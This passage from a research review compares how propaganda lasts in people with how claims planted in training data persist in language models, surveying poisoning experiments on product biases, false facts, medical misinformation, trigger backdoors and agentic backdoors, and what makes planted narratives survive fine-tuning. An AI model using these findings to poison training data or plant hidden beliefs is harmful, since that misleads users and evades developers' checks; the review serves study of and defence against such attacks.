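Established beliefs are also hard to change because people may not look at the evidence against them. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to software that gets around China's internet censorship. For the first four months, they also encouraged some of the students, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with news quizzes that had small cash prizes.

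SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that fewer than 5% of students given free access to censorship-bypassing software, but no encouragement, used it to read foreign news. Students encouraged with prizes went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. They also learned more about censored events and reported 21.3% lower trust in the Chinese government than students without access to uncensored news.

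Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. The students had kept the official view of China partly because they saw no reason to check it, which is different from resisting evidence. Their new attitudes also persisted, but they were still reading foreign news, so the experiment doesn't show how long a brief correction would last on its own.

A much shorter intervention did produce a lasting change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three exchanges lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one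 experiment and 12.3 points more in another.

In the experiment with the larger effect, the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. About 14% did not respond, but even if all of them had gone back to their original view, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, about three quarters of its initial size. But most participants did not abandon their theory. Only 27.4% of those who had debated it with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, and the average effect was only about 6 points among people who considered the theory most important to their view of the world.

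Those figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan announced on behalf of the journal's publisher that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect was present after two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan had also reproduced the results in two independent experiments. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, tested changes to the dialogue and found the effect under most of them.

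Argument can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase. These corrections look more complete than those in the continued influence experiments, but participants who lower their rating of a claim may still use it to explain something else.

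### Germany's occupation zones

After 1945, the Allies tried to correct the beliefs of the German population by controlling the press, rewriting school curricula, and removing Nazi party members from public posts. An earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), used the 1996 and 2006 surveys to test whether the differences between the Allies' programmes were still visible in German attitudes half a century later.

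The American denazification programme was the most intrusive and affected about a quarter of the people in the American zone. Officials made many Germans visit concentration camps or watch films about the Holocaust. They often punished minor offenders quickly and left the most important cases until last, when many serious offenders escaped punishment. German support for the programme in the American zone fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949. The British concentrated on powerful Nazis and disrupted fewer lives, and in 1946 the German public generally wanted them to go further.

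In the later surveys, 6.7% of respondents in the former American zone were committed anti-Semites, compared with 3.9% in the British zone, 3.0% in the Soviet zone and 7.6% in the French zone. Some of these areas had been more anti-Semitic to begin with, but adjusting for votes between 1890 and 1933 reduced the gap between the American and British zones only from 2.8 points to 2.5. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that the American programme failed because it seemed unfair and caused resentment.

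Their evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Each zone was a large region, so any other lasting difference between northern and southern Germany could produce the same gap. To reduce this problem, Voigtländer and Voth compared towns within 100 kilometres of the border between the American and British zones. The British side was less anti-Semitic when they adjusted for Nazi votes, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they adjusted for votes for the older anti-Semitic parties. The French figure comes from only a few cities, and the Soviet zone then spent forty years under East German rule, so neither is good evidence of the occupation's own effect.

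Surveys from postwar Germany suggest that several years of compulsory re-education left much of the population's anti-Semitism in place. The American military government classed almost 40% of Germans as anti-Semites in 1946 and found a similar share in 1948. German surveys in the early 1950s found about a third. The definitions varied, so the exact decline is uncertain.

### Why some effects last and others fade

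Repetition alone can't explain why the effect of growing up in Nazi Germany lasts for decades, even though the amount of exposure is the most obvious difference between that and seeing a campaign advertisement. If the effect of each day's message halved every four days, the total effect of daily messages would level off at about six times the effect of one message. Once the messages stopped, half of that total would still disappear in four days.

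The small part of the effect that fades slowly could add up over years of exposure. If 5% of each day's effect never faded, then after twelve years of daily messages this part would total more than 200 times the effect of one day. Attitudes can't grow without limit, and nobody knows whether any of the slow part is permanent, because Hill and colleagues tracked it for only six weeks. But the calculation shows that rapid decay in a short experiment is compatible with a lasting effect from years of exposure. Their model of a presidential race shows a modest version of this. For a candidate who ran twice as many advertisements as the opponent, the first five weeks contributed about as much to the final effect as the last week did.

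Age may matter too, but none of these experiments tested young children, so they can't show whether a message fades more slowly when people hear it in childhood. The long-run studies don't answer the question either, since adult experience of communism also seems to have shaped attitudes. The adults in the advertising studies may have been unusually easy to sway for a short time. Hill and colleagues point out that attentive voters tend to make up their minds before the last weeks of a campaign, so those still undecided tend to be people who think less about what they hear.

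The two kinds of evidence also differ in who controls the message. Campaign advertisements compete with the other side's, and Hill and colleagues observe that most cancel out. A regime that silences its critics doesn't face this competition, and the Beijing experiment suggests that this advantage can last even after people gain access to other sources. But people can still hear other views at home. In cities where left-wing parties had been strongest before 1933, the 2012 working paper found no significant excess of anti-Semitism among Germans born between 1920 and 1939.

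Family and friends can therefore weaken a message or help it persist. In the 1996 survey, a city's Nazi vote in the 1920s predicted hostility to Jews among respondents whose families agreed about foreigners, but not among those whose families disagreed. Voigtländer and Voth did not find the same contrast for general hostility when they used votes for the older anti-Semitic parties, so the result is only moderately reliable. They also acknowledge that the causation could run either way, since shared prejudice can produce agreement. Local attitudes persisted less in cities that took in many German refugees from the east after the war, as would be expected if neighbours passed those attitudes on.

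The choice of campaigns to study exaggerates the contrast. Economists looked for the effects of Nazi schooling sixty years later because the regime had been so destructive and its propaganda so extensive. Few researchers would look for lasting effects of a campaign that had already failed, so the long-run literature probably makes such effects look more common than they are. Experimenters can include failures, as Gerber and colleagues did with Perry's radio advertisements, which had no significant effect. But the longest experiment on political or conspiracy beliefs described here, the Beijing study, lasted only 18 months.

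## How models store and forget text, compared with people

The studies of people suggest five questions that researchers can test on a language model:

- Does text that appears early in training have more lasting influence than text that appears late? Nazi schooling had lasting effects on children, but communism also seems to have shaped adults.
- How much does repetition add? The effects of years of exposure outlasted those of a few weeks of advertising.
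- Does a narrative last longer if it fits what the model has already learned? Nazi schooling had its largest effects where anti-Semitism was already common.
- Does an opposing account weaken the narrative? Western broadcasts may have limited how much of the official view East Germans absorbed.
- Does one model pass the narrative on to another, as parents seem to pass attitudes on to their children?

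The mechanics of training suggest an answer to each question, but these answers are only predictions about planted narratives.

### How an update makes a claim more probable

Suppose a training document says that a war began "because of NATO expansion". After "because of", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program takes the probability p that the model gave the actual next token, "NATO", and computes a loss, −log p, which is large when p is small. It then works backwards through the network to find how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of these moves.

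Before the model produces probabilities, it gives each possible token a score. If an update could change the scores directly, the changes would be

score of the actual next token: +η(1 − p)

score of any other token i: −ηp_i

where η is the learning rate and p_i is the probability of token i. A continuation that the model considered 2% likely gets a push of 0.98η, while one it considered 90% likely gets only 0.1η. Surprising text therefore changes the model more than predictable text. The formula contains nothing about whether the claim is true or who wrote it.

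Training on a claim changes the model's weights, and each weight affects predictions about many subjects. Later training on unrelated text can therefore reverse some of those changes, which is called interference. The claim's influence shrinks as other updates accumulate, even though nothing deletes it.

A model might also forget because it runs out of room, but there is some evidence against this. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes models that learned to answer search queries with the right web page. Quadrupling the number of pages from 8 million to 32 million did not weaken what the models had learned about the first part of a page's identifier, as long as the amount of training after each example was the same. A much smaller model, or one trained on much more text, could still run out of room. According to earlier work summarised in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition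 of Language Models* (2026), a model without enough parameters stores the more frequent facts first.

### How quickly a new fact fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this process directly. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 120 invented passages added to the data, such as an account of a government on Mars. A third of the passages appeared once, a third appeared ten times word for word, and a third ten times in different wordings. The repeats were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens.

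After each training step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct endings of statements about the passages. Some statements were copied from a passage, some reworded it, and some combined information from several sentences. The probability rose sharply after each exposure to a passage and fell until the next. The model learned facts by accumulating these small gains, each of which partly faded. The probability rose most for copied statements and least for those that combined information, though for the latter it usually fell more slowly.

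Chang and colleagues call the decline a power law, although the equation they fitted is a straight line on a logarithmic time scale:

R(t) = a × log₁₀(τ/t)

R is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, a is the share lost each time t grows tenfold, and τ is the time at which nothing remains. R compares the model with its own state before the first exposure, rather than with a clean control as the retention measure defined earlier does.

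For identical passages and copied statements, the 7-billion-parameter model had a value of a of about 0.25 after 500 billion tokens of pretraining. The estimate of τ was about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. These values give the following curve:

| Steps since the peak | Further training text | Share of the gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 billion tokens | 75% |
| 250 | 1 billion tokens | 50% |
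| 2,500 | 10 billion tokens | 25% |
| 25,000 | 105 billion tokens | 0% |

The first 25 steps remove as much as the last 22,500. This curve is only illustrative. The researchers followed the model for about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so the bottom two rows are extrapolations, and other models and settings would give other values. They also measured probabilities and did not check how the model would answer a question.

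The effects of campaign advertisements on people fade faster at first than later. *FOREVER* (2026) found the same pattern in a small model that learned a series of tasks, with forgetting about seven times faster at first. The similarity doesn't imply a similar cause, because people forget over days and models forget over training updates.

Forgetting depends more on the number of updates than on the amount of text they cover. When Chang and colleagues made each batch 16 times smaller, the estimated point of complete forgetting fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Measured in steps, it fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. Most of the drop in tokens therefore came from smaller batches producing more updates for the same amount of text. *Octen-WebGR* reports a more direct test, in which forgetting depended on the sum of the learning rates over all later steps, whatever the batch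 size. Post-training on a large dataset could therefore leave a planted narrative mostly intact if the learning rate is low.

Chang and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a fact that recurs too rarely, because each gain disappears before the next one arrives. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, but with a gradual threshold. In its simplest model, retention depends on the ratio

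(1 − d)ηp / d

where p is now the chance that a training step contains the pattern and d is the share forgotten at each step. If the mixture of text stays the same, retention approaches a ceiling, so training for longer does not strengthen a narrative indefinitely.

### Copies and restatements

The same words come before the claim in every exact copy, so the model can reduce its loss by linking the next word to that particular string. Varied restatements share little except the claim, so updates that link particular words tend to cancel out, while updates that link the subject to the claim add up. Varied restatements should therefore make it easier for the model to produce the claim when answering a question that wasn't in the training text.

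The clearest evidence that varied examples teach a model more than repeated ones comes from search queries. *Octen-WebGR* describes a test in which every page received 16 training examples, either two queries repeated eight times each or 16 different queries. On new queries for the same pages, the model ranked the right page first 18.6% of the time after the repeated queries and 30.6% after the varied ones, up from 12.0% before this training. The number of examples was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference, though a link between a query and a page is much simpler than a narrative.

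Chang and colleagues found that when training passages varied in wording, reworded statements gained almost as much as copied ones. They also argue that models forget identical passages faster, but their figures support this less consistently. In the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens, copied statements lost 25% of their gain per tenfold increase in steps when the passages had been identical, and 21% when they had been reworded. In the 1-billion-parameter model at a similar stage, the loss was 24% with identical passages and 26% with reworded ones. With small batches, the larger model lost 31% in both cases. Restating a claim in different words seems to help the model use it more widely, but only sometimes to slow forgetting.

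*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could recall facts after fine-tuning only if pretraining had presented them in several forms. If the same is true of narratives, a story that many state outlets retell in their own words should influence answers more than the same number of copies of one article. The retellings would also remain in the training data after developers removed duplicate documents.

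Repeating a text more often also strengthens its effect on a model. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into a small model's midtraining between 1 and 32 times, the effect on the papers' predictability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. One copy made each token about 2% more probable on average, and 32 copies roughly doubled its probability. These results concern the papers' wording, not their claims.

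### Early and late text

Neural networks can have something like a critical period, an early stage when training has effects that later training can't undo. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained an image classifier first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted more than the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the network never fully recovered, even after 160 passes through the sharp pictures. Its error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp ones.

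Turning the early pictures upside down or shuffling their labels did no lasting harm. Blur had kept the network from learning to detect fine detail, while the other changes left that detail in the pictures. A false account of a war seems more like a wrong label than a blurred picture, so this work gives little reason to expect an early narrative to become permanent.

Language models also seem to lack a natural critical period for language. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024), the researchers had to make the weights harder to change partway through training before models behaved like people who learn a second language after childhood. Chang and colleagues found no decline in the ability to learn new facts either. Their larger model learned about as much from a passage after 1.5 trillion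 tokens of training as after 170 billion, although they didn't test the very beginning of pretraining.

With the learning rate held constant, recent text should affect a model more, because fewer updates have interfered with it. But developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so late text has a weaker effect to begin with. Banaei and colleagues separated these two influences by comparing their model with its clean twin throughout midtraining. Documents from the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates had an average peak effect of 0.084 (in units of log probability per token) and kept at most 21% of it. Documents from after update 20,000 had an average peak of 0.022 but kept up to 82%. Multiplying each peak by the share kept gives about 0.018 in both cases, so the timing of a document made almost no difference to its effect at the end of midtraining.

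This balance depends on the learning-rate schedule. Text should last best if it appears late but before the learning rate has fallen too far. *Octen-WebGR* compared examples that had almost the same amount of learning still to come. Examples seen at 79% of the maximum learning rate improved the model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for those seen at 35%. The pattern may be less clear for facts in ordinary pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model learned and forgot facts throughout, with the largest share learned in the last 20,000 steps, but found no correlation with the learning-rate schedule.

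Early text can have other lasting effects, even if the model no longer reproduces it. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026), language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters spent the first half of training on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English. Those that started with something other than English ended up worse at predicting English text. They had also seen much less English, which could explain part of the gap, although Harwani and Zheng thought each half was long enough for the models to learn most of what they could. The finding is about how early data impairs later learning and doesn't show that a specific early claim survives.

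Models can also forget less of what they learn late in training if they saw some of it earlier. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models on text about music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models had already seen part or all of the music text during pretraining. All the models predicted music text about equally well before the chemistry training, but those with early exposure had forgotten less afterwards. Moving some of the music text into pretraining helped even when the total amount stayed the same. This suggests that a developer who can repeat a planted narrative at several stages of training has an advantage in making it last, and that a test straight after training may not show how long it will last.

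Starting as early as possible is not always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added examples of refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Models generating text in the ordinary way were often safest when this material started at 20% or 60%, but starting at the beginning worked best with a method that discarded continuations likely to be harmful. Later starts also meant less safety material, so the experiment didn't completely isolate timing. But models with less of it sometimes did better, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

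Developers generally shuffle pretraining text, so a model may train on a 2015 article after one from 2023. This may help explain why four models in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) sometimes gave an outdated fact even though they could give the newer one when the question specified a time. The old fact may appear in more documents. A story that a government has told for twenty years could have the same advantage, whatever order the documents come in.

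### Existing knowledge and opposing accounts

A claim that fits what a model has already learned starts with a higher probability, so its probability has to rise less for it to become the most likely answer. Each update is smaller, though, because the claim is less surprising. The fit probably helps more afterwards, when other documents that agree with the claim keep reinforcing it, much as prejudiced neighbours reinforce a person's beliefs.

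*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models in continual pretraining learned almost nothing about names that had been rare in their original training text. They learned about common names but later forgot part of it. A data void, a topic on which few reliable sources exist, may therefore not be the easiest place to plant a story. The story would face little competition there, but the model might also know too little about the subject to learn the story from a few documents.

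The mechanics make a simple prediction about opposing accounts. Suppose identical words lead to account A in a share q of documents and to account B in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. The model should therefore learn how common each account is, regardless of which has better evidence.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, found roughly this pattern for simple facts. They continued the pretraining of models with up to 7 billion parameters on true and false versions of 52 facts, such as the name of the fastest land animal. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% of the time when half were false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were false. Typically another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither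 version. Among the answers that matched one of the versions, the share that were false was fairly close to the share of false statements in the text.

The training text contained only these facts, so exposure to them was far more concentrated than it would be in a normal corpus. Prior knowledge did not always protect the models, and common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

Accounts of a real war also appear in different contexts. If one account appears mainly in Russian state media and the other mainly in Western newspapers, a model can predict both well by learning which style goes with which account. Adding opposing text might then make the planted narrative rarer in ordinary answers, but the model could still repeat it when a question resembles the text it came from. Refutations can have mixed effects too, because they usually state the narrative first and the model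 learns to predict those words as well.

### Passing a narrative to another model

A model learns from another model's text in the same way as from any other text, so a narrative should spread if the first model writes it often enough and the developer keeps that text in the training data. The first model may also express the narrative in many ways, which should help the second model learn it. But a story about Ukraine will rarely come up in mathematics exercises, so what gets passed on depends on what the developer asks the first model to write.

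When someone copies a model's weights and fine-tunes the copy, it starts with everything the original learned, whereas a child has to learn the parents' beliefs.

### Where the comparison fails

A model's weights change only during training, so it forgets a planted narrative only when someone trains it further, whereas people forget in the course of ordinary life. A model also has no family, friends or organisation to repeat the story to it, and its conversations don't reinforce the narrative unless a developer later trains on them.

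People can also reject a message because they distrust its source or see it as an attack on their identity. A training update, by contrast, makes the text more probable whoever wrote it. Training documents often lack clear information about their origin, so a model may learn a claim without learning who made it. This resembles the way people forget a source, but the model may never have had the information.

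Models keep some trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model on six sets of facts, one after another, using made-up names. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the facts mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing. A model might therefore treat recently planted claims differently from older ones, although the experiment didn't test whether models use this information without being trained to.

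The most useful difference between models and people is that researchers can copy a model and train the copies differently. They can place the same narrative early in one copy's training and late in another's, or add an opposing account to only one copy's data. But full-scale pretraining is expensive, and the experiments on data order described here mostly used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Larger models may be less affected by data order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that differences in training stability between data orders narrowed as models grew. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that larger models kept their ability to learn new material for longer, but that size alone was unlikely to preserve it indefinitely.

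## Experiments that plant claims during pretraining

Claims planted in pretraining text can still influence a model after post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant, although in small models most of the influence disappears during that stage. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues and from Graf and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on planted text and tested them again after post-training.

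### The first test on finished assistants

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1% of this, or about 100 million tokens. It made claims about 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that could be compared factually. They picked the favoured product at random, but for the factual pairs they always favoured the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

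For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that agreed with the planted belief and one that contradicted it. The researchers put 40 of them into the training text as conversations between a user and an assistant, with the planted answer, and kept the other ten for testing. A good score therefore meant that the belief carried over to new wording, but not that it affected related subjects.

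The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each question's two answers, for instance that HP makes better printers than Epson or the reverse. A model's score was the share of questions on which the planted answer was more probable. The measure is sensitive, but it ignores the size of the gap, so a model that finds the planted answer only slightly more probable gets the same score as one that would almost never give the other answer.

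After supervised fine-tuning and preference training on two public datasets, the models still favoured the planted answers about both products and facts more often than clean models did. The published charts show increases of no more than 25 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues gave no matching scores for the base models, only examples of their output, such as a recommendation of HP over Epson. Like the German survey data on Nazi schooling, this experiment gives a value for E_after but not for E_before, so nobody can calculate retention from it.

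The study's often-quoted threshold of 0.001% of training tokens applies only to the gibberish backdoor, the researchers' most effective attack. It does not show how much propaganda would be needed to give an assistant a lasting belief.

### Retention in models of different sizes

Graf and colleagues later tested beliefs at the lower share. They wrote 60 short questions and answers for each of three of the same product pairs, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes with planted text at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens, using one pair of companies per model. They also trained a clean model of each size for comparison. They then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning on public examples of chat and safe behaviour, with no planted text.

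The table gives the effect of the planted text in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning, with retention in brackets. Each figure is an average over the three pairs of companies.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) |
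| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) |

At the 0.1% share, the effect before fine-tuning was about the same at every model size, so retention fell from 40% to under 15% because the effect after fine-tuning was weaker in the larger models. At the 0.001% share, retention fell mainly because the effect before fine-tuning nearly quadrupled with model size, while the effect after fine-tuning stayed between 1.5 and 4.2 points.

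Adding more planted text made little difference to the largest assistant. Planting a hundred times as much text raised the effect in the 1.3-billion-parameter base model from 11.2 to 19.0 points, but after fine-tuning the effects were 2.3 and 2.6 points. The last two figures are small and may be partly noise, since the test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies and the tables give no margins of error.

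A fixed share also means more copies for a larger model, because Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens of text per parameter. Forty questions and answers of roughly 50 tokens each total 2,000 tokens. To fill 0.1% of the training text, each one must have appeared about 1,300 times for the smallest model and 26,000 times for the largest. So the largest models retained less despite training on each text twenty times as often. Real propaganda is retold in varied ways, which might carry over to an assistant better than such extreme repetition of the same text.

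The layout of the planted text also mattered. The table shows results for text that labelled the speakers as user and assistant. Graf and colleagues also tested text with question-and-answer labels and text with no labels, which is closest to how a claim would look in an ordinary comment or article. Without labels, the smallest model kept about half of the effect (17.7 points before fine-tuning and 9.0 after), but the largest kept none (18.2 before and −0.3 after).

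Forgetting may not explain the whole drop, because Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the layout of its planted text but each assistant in its own chat format. The drop therefore combines the effects of fine-tuning and the change in layout. A larger model may be better at learning that a preference belongs with a particular kind of text, so the preference could survive fine-tuning and still not show up in a chat. Testing the assistants in the original layout would help separate the two effects.

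### Would a frontier model retain even less?

For every planted share in the table, retention was lower at 709 million parameters than at 65 million, but rose again at 1.3 billion. This is only weak support for the idea that retention keeps falling with size. If it did, a frontier model would keep almost nothing of a planted preference.

The trend doesn't continue in other experiments either. Zhang and colleagues still found a bias in assistants of up to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear relationship between model size and the strength of the planted beliefs. Their planted conversations imitated the chat formats of five existing models, which may have helped the beliefs carry over. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a triggered behaviour, with larger models more likely to keep it through supervised fine-tuning,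 preference training and reinforcement learning.

Another reason for caution is that Graf and colleagues fine-tuned models of every size with the same learning rate, whereas developers often use lower rates for larger models. Forgetting seems to depend on the sum of the learning rates over later updates, so the larger models may have forgotten more than they would in practice. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning removes most of a planted preference from a model with about a billion parameters, but it is unknown whether a model a hundred times larger would keep more or less.

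### Medical misinformation

False medical claims could do more direct harm than a preference for one car maker. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues, reports that a small amount of planted misinformation can produce models that endanger patients.

Alber and colleagues first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant training text on one of three medical topics with misinformation. According to TechSpot, the resulting models produced more misinformation about those topics and more harmful content about unrelated medical subjects. The researchers then lowered the share to find out how little misinformation would still do harm. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines, spread over about 2,000 articles. Harmful content increased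 by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

In that test, the planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the same share as in the gibberish experiment, so the two findings are easy to confuse. TechSpot also reports that over 7% of the answers at this share contained incorrect information. That figure includes any errors a clean model would have made, so the increase is a better measure of the planted text's effect.

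The vaccine result suggests that misinformation can have some effect on a model even at 0.001% of the training data, which fits the 11.2-point shift that Graf and colleagues found in their largest base model at the same share. These medical results show how easily misinformation gets in, but none of them compares a model before and after post-training. The effect may not last, since the shift in Graf and colleagues' model fell to 2.3 points after post-training.

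### Planting claims in a model that already knows the answer

Developers also update existing models with new documents, where a false claim has to displace what the model already learned. That happened in the experiment by Churina and colleagues, whose models gave more false answers as the share of false statements in the new text rose.

Within a single training run, a model would keep the same preference for a long stretch and then switch to the false answer within a few updates. When every statement was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 updates. A developer who tested a model early in such a run might therefore find nothing wrong.

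Churina and colleagues looked for where the change had happened by running a retrained model on a question and replacing its internal activity at one layer with that of a clean model. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in the later layers and less well on facts where the retrained model strongly preferred the false answer. Because the replacement activity comes from the clean model, the method can't show that the retrained model had kept the true answer in some hidden form.

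The planted answers also made the models less accurate when researchers asked about the same facts in Russian, but the models gave unclear answers more often than the planted ones. An audit that checked the Russian answers only for the planted claim would have missed some of this loss of accuracy.

Churina and colleagues did not train the models further, so they did not measure how long the false answers would last. Their experiment does test how durable the original facts were, and a short update that covered little else replaced many of them. A similarly concentrated correction might displace a planted narrative, but a developer would first have to know which narrative to correct.

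### A story that outlasted its number

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied a claim closer to a political narrative. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts contained both a false number and a story about who was to blame, and a model might retain one without the other.

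Tian and Rizoiu continued training Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, with three runs for each. They then gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the prompts did not mention arson. Models trained on the misleading posts wrote that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text. The models trained on the misleading posts made the claim most often in public briefings, in seven of nine.

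The models often repeated the story of the arrests without the figure of 183. Tian and Rizoiu also varied the figure and the wording of the posts separately. They found that the misleading wording led models to report arrests even when the posts gave the correct figure, 24, so correcting the figure alone would not have stopped the story.

This is the best evidence so far that a narrative can survive the loss of one of its parts. A simpler explanation, however, is that exact numbers are harder to retain than general statements, whether or not those statements blame anyone. The results also varied between runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a far higher share than in the pretraining experiments, and the researchers tested only one story.

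Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment raises a problem for every study that compares the probabilities of two answers. They trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 statements for each country. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then used a game in which a fixed program chose one of eight cities based on a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements.

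The direct test could also understate the effect of false training on a model. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the planted one. In those cases, the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 (in log probability per token), a change that a count of right and wrong preferences misses. The small effects left in Graf and colleagues' assistants might likewise accompany a larger shift in the underlying probabilities, so a low retention score does not prove that the planted text has stopped affecting the model.

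### Why 250 documents is not a threshold for narratives

The claim that 250 documents can compromise a model of any size comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents with a trigger followed by gibberish. A hundred such documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

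The number of planted documents can stay constant however much clean text a developer adds, because an odd trigger string appears nowhere else. The planted documents remain the model's only evidence about what follows the trigger.

A planted narrative about a well-known war has to compete with other accounts. If a corpus contains 250 planted documents about the war and 9,750 that contradict them, the planted account makes up 2.5% of the coverage. With 20 times as much ordinary text, there would be 195,000 opposing documents, and the same 250 would make up only 0.13%. If the model learns roughly how common each account is, as expected from the mechanics of training, it becomes about 20 times less likely to produce the planted one. The absolute number of planted documents could still matter in a data void, where there is little other text on the topic.

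Which account a model learns can depend on writing style as well as how often each account appears. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflict, models tend to favour claims in formal prose with few spelling errors. They attribute this to a broader tendency to favour text that shares features with most of the training data. A polished article from a state news agency may therefore influence a model more than a carelessly written comment, a difference that can't be measured by counting documents alone.

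True claims may also have an advantage, at least in mathematics. Models trained on both correct and incorrect solutions tend to prefer the correct ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) attributes this to how predictable the errors are. Random mistakes are hard to learn because they follow no rule, but a coherent system of false answers doesn't have this disadvantage. Propaganda is often coherent, with many outlets repeating the same causes and culprit. History also has no rule that generates the right answer, as arithmetic does, so true accounts of a war may not have much of an advantage to begin with.

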